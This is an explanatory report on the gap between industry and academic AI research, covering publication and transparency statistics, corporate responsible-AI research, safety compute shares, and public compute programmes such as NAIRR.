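If the leading companies keep more of their work to themselves, a count of papers will understate how far ahead they are. There is good evidence that they disclose less about their main products. Stanford University (2025) reports that, among the six companies scored in every edition of an annual transparency index, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. Meta released no technical report for its flagship model Llama 4, and British lawmakers criticized Google for publishing its report on Gemini 2.5 late. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it fully open for four.

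Besiroglu and colleagues had found a similar difference in ordinary research. They examined 94 papers from the NeurIPS conference that introduced new models, and recorded whether each team had released its code. About 81% of all-academic teams had. Their regression implies that the odds of releasing code were 0.22 times as high for an all-industry team, or a probability of about 49%. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 94 papers, but the difference is in the same direction as in the later evidence.

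Industry also produced fewer of the 100 most-cited AI publications, falling from 19 of those published in 2022 to six of those published in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The decline is smaller than it looks because this count puts joint papers with universities in a separate category. Google alone contributed to seven of the 2024 papers, more than the six credited to industry. Citations to recent papers are still accumulating, so the ranking may change.

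Companies in general are publishing more AI research, contrary to the claim that they publish less. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) collected about 127,000 AI papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between 2021 and 2025, and used a language model to sort them by the authors' employers. Papers by company researchers alone rose from 729 to 2,594 a year, and papers by mixed teams rose from 2,528 to 7,441. Academic papers grew at a similar pace. Of the papers that could be classified, 38% had a company author in 2021 and 35% in 2025. More than a third of the 2025 papers had no clear affiliation. If such papers are divided in the same proportions as the study's hand-checked samples, the company share is about 35% for 2021 and 36% for 2025. Industry's share of open research has therefore stayed about the same while the total number of papers has more than tripled.

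These findings are compatible because "industry" includes thousands of firms. A bank's paper on detecting fraud counts as much as a laboratory's paper revealing how it trained a frontier model. In July 2026 *Science* published a news story, excerpted by the blog Roughly Daily, headlined "AI's top startups are barely publishing their research". If a few leading laboratories stop publishing while other companies publish more, the total can still rise. Paper counts therefore understate those laboratories' lead, and it is impossible to tell by how much from published papers alone.

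### Papers from universities, models from companies

Academia still produced most AI publications in 2024, with 68.1% to industry's 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI's count of papers with known author affiliations. That count includes publications of every standard, so industry's share is lower than it would be in a count of papers at leading conferences.

Hao and colleagues found a similar imbalance at selective conferences in research on foundation models, an area where companies' models dominate. In their collection of papers from 2022 to 2024, 611 academic institutions produced 4,851 papers, 163 companies produced 1,425, and hospitals, independent researchers and others produced 239. These figures add up to 6,515, so they evidently include rejected and withdrawn submissions as well as the 5,889 accepted papers.

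Industry's share of this collection is about 22%, well below the 38% in the *Science* article, but the counting rules differ. Hao and colleagues assigned each paper to its senior author's institution, so a paper by nine Google researchers and a senior professor would count as academic in their study but as industry in the *Science* article. The two percentages therefore do not show that industry's share fell after 2020.

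Universities also lead partly because there are hundreds of them. The average company in the collection produced slightly more papers than the average academic institution, 8.7 compared with 7.9. Google and Microsoft each published more than any university, followed by Tsinghua, Meta and Stanford.

The kind of work matters more than the number of institutions. Only 13.3% of the papers dealt mainly with pre-training, the expensive first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data. Nearly half were about using existing models, and another 36.1% were about adapting them. The most common models were Meta's Llama, whose parameters anyone can download, and OpenAI's GPT. A researcher can write a good paper about Llama with four GPUs, although building Llama took thousands. One company's model can thus lead to hundreds of university papers, so industry can lead in building models while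 universities lead in publishing papers.

This pattern began before ChatGPT. Besiroglu and colleagues counted the NeurIPS papers that studied BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, or its close relatives. They found 20 in 2019 and 65 in 2021, the latter about 3% of that year's conference papers. Academics had little part in building the largest models. Of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022, company labs alone built 16 and universities alone built one.

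To see whether academics were also leaving compute-intensive topics, Besiroglu and colleagues examined about 1.2 million publications in the 25 largest subfields of machine learning. They counted words in the abstracts that suggest heavy compute use, such as "GPU" and "large-scale", and compared the change from 2012 to 2021 with the change in the share of papers whose authors were all academics. A 10% rise in such words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the academic-only share across all subfields and a 2.76% fall in language modelling.

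The association fits Ahmed's account, but it has other possible causes. When a topic becomes profitable, companies may enter it and bring their hardware, so both numbers change even if no academic is priced out. The word list is also loose, since it includes "size", "days" and "engineering". A professor who adds one company co-author also drops out of the academic-only group while still working on the topic. The 2020 study found that most of the new corporate papers were joint work of this kind, so part of the apparent academic retreat is due to collaboration with companies.

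Joint work could in principle give universities a share in the companies' lead, but the sectors still work mostly apart. Maganur and Kejriwal compared the actual number of mixed papers with the number they would expect if authors teamed up at random. If a proportion p of all authors are academics and the rest work in industry, a paper with k authors includes both with probability:

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ

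If four-fifths of authors were academics and co-authors were matched at random, 67% of five-author papers would be mixed. The actual share was well below the random level in every major subfield. This means that most academics who study the leading models work from outside the companies, with whatever access the companies choose to give them. It doesn't prove that companies shut academics out, because random mixing is an unrealistic standard when people mostly write with nearby colleagues.

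## What companies leave unstudied, and the case for public compute

Companies build most of the leading models, so they are well placed to study the harms those models can cause. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (revised January 2026), Ahmed and colleagues measured how much of this work companies publish. They define responsible AI research as the study of AI's ethical, social and legal implications, such as biased predictions, loss of privacy and unclear accountability. It overlaps only partly with technical safety research, which aims to prevent model behavior that developers did not intend.

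### Counting responsible AI papers

Ahmed and colleagues collected 679,919 peer-reviewed papers published from 2010 to 2022 by the 1,771 firms that held at least one US patent in AI. They compared these with 5,265,419 papers from 100 leading universities in computer science research. To identify responsible AI papers, they trained a classifier on 7,355 examples, using papers from three responsible AI conferences as the positive cases. One component scored each paper's abstract, which had a 70% weight, and another scored its title and the name of the journal or conference. Any paper with a combined score above 50% counted as responsible AI.

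The classifier was right about 92.4% of the 500 randomly chosen papers that the team checked by hand. But only about one paper in 500 in the whole collection deals with responsible AI, so a classifier could miss nearly all of those and still be right about most papers. It is more reassuring that two other methods, a keyword search and classification by a Google language model, also showed that companies publish proportionally less responsible AI research than universities do.

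Of the 519 firms with any AI research papers, 34.5% had at least one on responsible AI. That figure is low partly because many firms publish few AI papers. If each AI paper had a 2.5% chance of being about responsible AI, the reference rate on Ahmed and colleagues' charts, a firm with ten papers would have a 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 78% chance of having none on the subject. A fairer comparison is between the 100 firms and 100 universities with the most AI papers. Those firms published about as much conventional AI research as the universities but less responsible AI research, though IBM, Google and Microsoft had rates similar to those of elite universities.

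Companies also expanded mainly in conventional research. Between 2018 and 2022, the share of papers with a company author rose from 29% to 37% at ten leading general AI conferences but stayed at roughly 20–23% at the three responsible AI conferences.

The two sectors also chose different topics. Companies wrote 391 of the 10,799 responsible AI papers whose authors all came from one sector. The company papers concentrated on technical problems such as explaining a model's outputs and making its predictions fairer, which can improve a product or satisfy a regulator. Academics wrote more about human rights, accountability and AI's environmental costs. Companies also tended to take up topics after academics had introduced them. If universities lost the capacity to work on these questions, companies would probably not take over the work.

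### Do the findings reach products?

Ahmed and colleagues used patent citations to examine whether research influenced commercial inventions. For example, an IBM patent on detecting unintended bias in chatbots cites a paper from a responsible AI conference. Such citations are rare. The table gives the number of papers that US patents cited.

| Papers cited | With company authors | With university authors |
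|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI, in all patents | 88 | 396 |
| Conventional AI, in all patents | 7,532 | 15,236 |
| Responsible AI, in AI patents | 3 | 17 |
| Conventional AI, in AI patents | 1,438 | 1,949 |

The raw counts overstate the neglect, because there are far fewer responsible AI papers to cite. For this analysis, Ahmed and colleagues added 3,471 company papers from the responsible AI conferences and the keyword search. If all of those count as responsible AI, patents cited about 2.5% of company papers on the subject, roughly half the 5.1% rate for all company papers. Part of the remaining gap probably reflects the papers' age, since patents take years to cite new research and the conferences in the sample date only from 2018.

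The data on AI patents also end in 2018, so the figures of 3 and 17 are very weak evidence. And companies can use research without patenting anything. IBM, for instance, released a free toolkit with more than 70 measures of fairness, which would not show up in a count of patent citations.

### What the paper counts leave out

Companies publish few responsible AI papers, but they contribute to a much larger share of the most-cited ones. Half of the 50 most-cited papers from the three conferences had at least one company author, and six had only company authors. Google contributed to ten and Microsoft to nine.

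The study is a poor guide to what today's frontier laboratories do about safety. It ends in 2022, excludes any firm without a US AI patent, and counts only peer-reviewed papers, while laboratories release much of their technical safety research on their own websites. Ahmed and colleagues mention substantial contributions from industry, such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a method of training a model on written principles, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, a set of tools for examining a model's internal workings.

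Compute is another measure of a company's effort. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposes that laboratories disclose how they divide their compute. It estimates that safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's AI research and development compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. The company added that this share does not represent its total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

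The estimate covers one company for one week, and Anthropic decided what to count as safety. That decision is difficult because safety research can also make models more capable, as the economist Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. Gan also cites two larger targets: OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to controlling superintelligent AI, and a 2024 call by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Neither target is directly comparable with Anthropic's 6%, because neither uses the same base.

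### The argument for independent safety research

In their *Science* article, Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson argue that outsiders can't study AI's risks properly without large models. Some abilities appear only in large models, and some faults, such as toxic language and stereotyping, can get worse as models grow. A university that can afford only small models may never see these effects, so its researchers need either access to company models or the means to build large ones. According to the University of Arkansas, Ahmed told *Nature* that academics would need a machine like Frontier, a US government supercomputer, to train models as large as industry's.

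Access to a system can be enough to audit it. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, an academic, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, documented gender and racial bias in commercial face recognition systems without having to build a rival system. Explaining why a model is biased, or testing a way to correct it, usually requires more, because researchers may need to examine its parameters or retrain it on different data.

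Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, meet part of that need. They let outsiders study a large model's internal workings and retrain it without paying for the original training. Some of these models are also small for their ability. Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, for example, has 32 billion parameters, which take up 64 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each and fit on a single 80-gigabyte A100 chip. Academics can therefore study some abilities that used to require a far bigger model.

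Running the largest models still takes more hardware than most academics have. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, the memory of 25 such chips. Compressing each parameter to half a byte reduces that to seven chips, but the typical academic in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues could use only four GPUs at a time. Open weights thus make public compute more useful, because a modest cluster can run and modify a model that no university could afford to train.

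Researchers can't learn how a particular closed model behaves by studying downloadable ones, and companies never release some of the models most relevant to safety. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's August 2026 description of an internal-only model as "somewhat more capable than Mythos 5". The model led by only 1.5 points on Anthropic's capability index, or about a month of progress, though thezvi suspects that the index understates the lead. Even a small lead matters if Anthropic uses the model for its own research, because outsiders cannot test it.

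The case for independent research is therefore strongest for closed and unreleased models, where better university hardware helps least. Researchers can already learn a great deal about how models in general fail, and how to correct them, using open-weight models and moderate amounts of compute.

### What Ahmed and his co-authors propose

In 2020 Ahmed and Wahed called on policymakers, universities and firms to tackle the compute divide together. The *Science* article and the Brookings report are more specific, recommending public compute and public datasets. The *Science* article gives priority to data in which companies have no immediate commercial interest, and suggests that countries too small to build their own AI systems pool resources with like-minded partners.

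Ahmed and Thompson also recommend that the United States fund salaries and research for selected academics, as Canada does through its Canada Research Chairs. Matching the best-paid industry scientists' premium of $1.5 million a year for just 100 professors would cost $150 million a year. Such a programme might still be a better use of funds than more hardware, since researchers in the CSET survey said they would spend extra money on staff before compute.

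Ahmed and Thompson also want the United States to admit more immigrants with AI skills, so that organisations unable to outbid large companies can still find good researchers. But companies would recruit from the same pool, so universities would benefit only if supply grew faster than industry's demand. They also recommend a more diverse workforce, because people from different backgrounds may choose problems that others overlook. Their evidence comes from medicine, where women scientists produced more patents focused on women's health, and the effect may not be as strong in AI.

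Finally, they call for giving academics or other public-minded experts the resources and access to audit the most consequential company systems. Ahmed and colleagues later suggested that firms disclose their responsible AI research and that governments fund such research independently of industry.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson want academia to have enough capacity to audit company models or build alternatives in the public interest, not to produce a fixed share of AI research. Policy could therefore succeed even if companies continued to build nine-tenths of the notable models. But a budget that is generous for auditing may be far too small for building alternatives.

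### Public compute so far

The main American scheme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), through which the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gives researchers access to compute, data and models. Its pilot began in January 2024 and supported about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026). In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run a permanent operations centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The money pays for coordination, a national portal, training and user support, so it makes existing machines easier to use but adds little computing power.

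Congress had not authorised a full-scale NAIRR when NSF invited bids for the centre, the technology news site FedScoop reported in *NSF announces up to $35 million to stand up AI research resource*. NSF has also announced $100 million for state and regional hubs to widen access to compute. The two programmes total up to $135 million, about 5% of the $2.6 billion that a federal task force proposed for NAIRR in 2023. That total excludes the machines and services that other agencies and companies contribute.

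Britain's main scheme, the AI Research Resource, gives researchers time on publicly funded supercomputers. The largest, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips and began full operation in 2025. The government plans to expand the scheme's capacity twentyfold by 2030.

The full American proposal for NAIRR, $2.6 billion over six years, comes to about $433 million a year, or 29% of what Alphabet spent on DeepMind alone in 2019. A frontier laboratory's spending commitments today are probably many times larger than DeepMind's were then. According to Allen and Taufer, the compute used to train notable models doubles roughly every five months, which is more than a fivefold increase each year, and NAIRR could not pay for a university to keep up with that growth.

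The same budget looks much better as support for ordinary research. Splitting $433 million equally among 900 teams would give each about $480,000 a year, enough to run 27 GPUs all year at an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour. With that compute, a team could train the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model about 14 times, since each run would occupy four A100s for 170 days. Many more academics could then run controlled experiments on training, though none could build a frontier model.

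### Objections to public compute

Public compute could send government money to the companies it is supposed to counterbalance. NAIRR has more than 25 private-sector partners by NSF's count, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Kelley, 2026, *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*). Supporters can reply that the aim is to give researchers capacity, not to reduce corporate profits. That reply is more convincing for public supercomputers than for rented cloud services, because a university that buys Nvidia's chips decides who uses them, while a cloud company can change its prices and terms.

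Donated services could also influence what academics study. A researcher with free credits for one company's model is likely to write about that model, even if the company asks for nothing in return. The risk is greater than with ordinary sponsorship because the researchers depend on the donor for their equipment. Publicly owned computers are most valuable for subjects that donors have little reason to support, such as AI's environmental harms.

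More compute may also fail to reach the universities that need it most. NSF already offers small, quickly approved allocations on its national computing systems, yet Allen and Taufer report that researchers at America's most research-intensive universities made up 71% of users from 2014 to 2023 and used about three-quarters of the computing time. A public scheme used in the same way would do little for the non-elite universities disadvantaged by the compute divide. Poorer universities may need technical staff and help with applications as well as computing time, and the new operations centre could provide some of that support.

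More public compute also would not automatically mean more safety research. NAIRR's goals include making AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy, but also speeding up scientific discovery and training workers. Much of any new capacity would probably go to fields such as medicine and materials science. A government that wanted independent safety research would have to fund it specifically.

The most serious limitation is that no amount of public compute gives outsiders access to a closed model. For that, they need the company's permission or a law that requires the company to grant access. Such access can be valuable. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing survey response as a negative answer. But the company still controls what the public learns. For METR's *Independent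 Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the assessors extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was free to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, but readers cannot examine that material.
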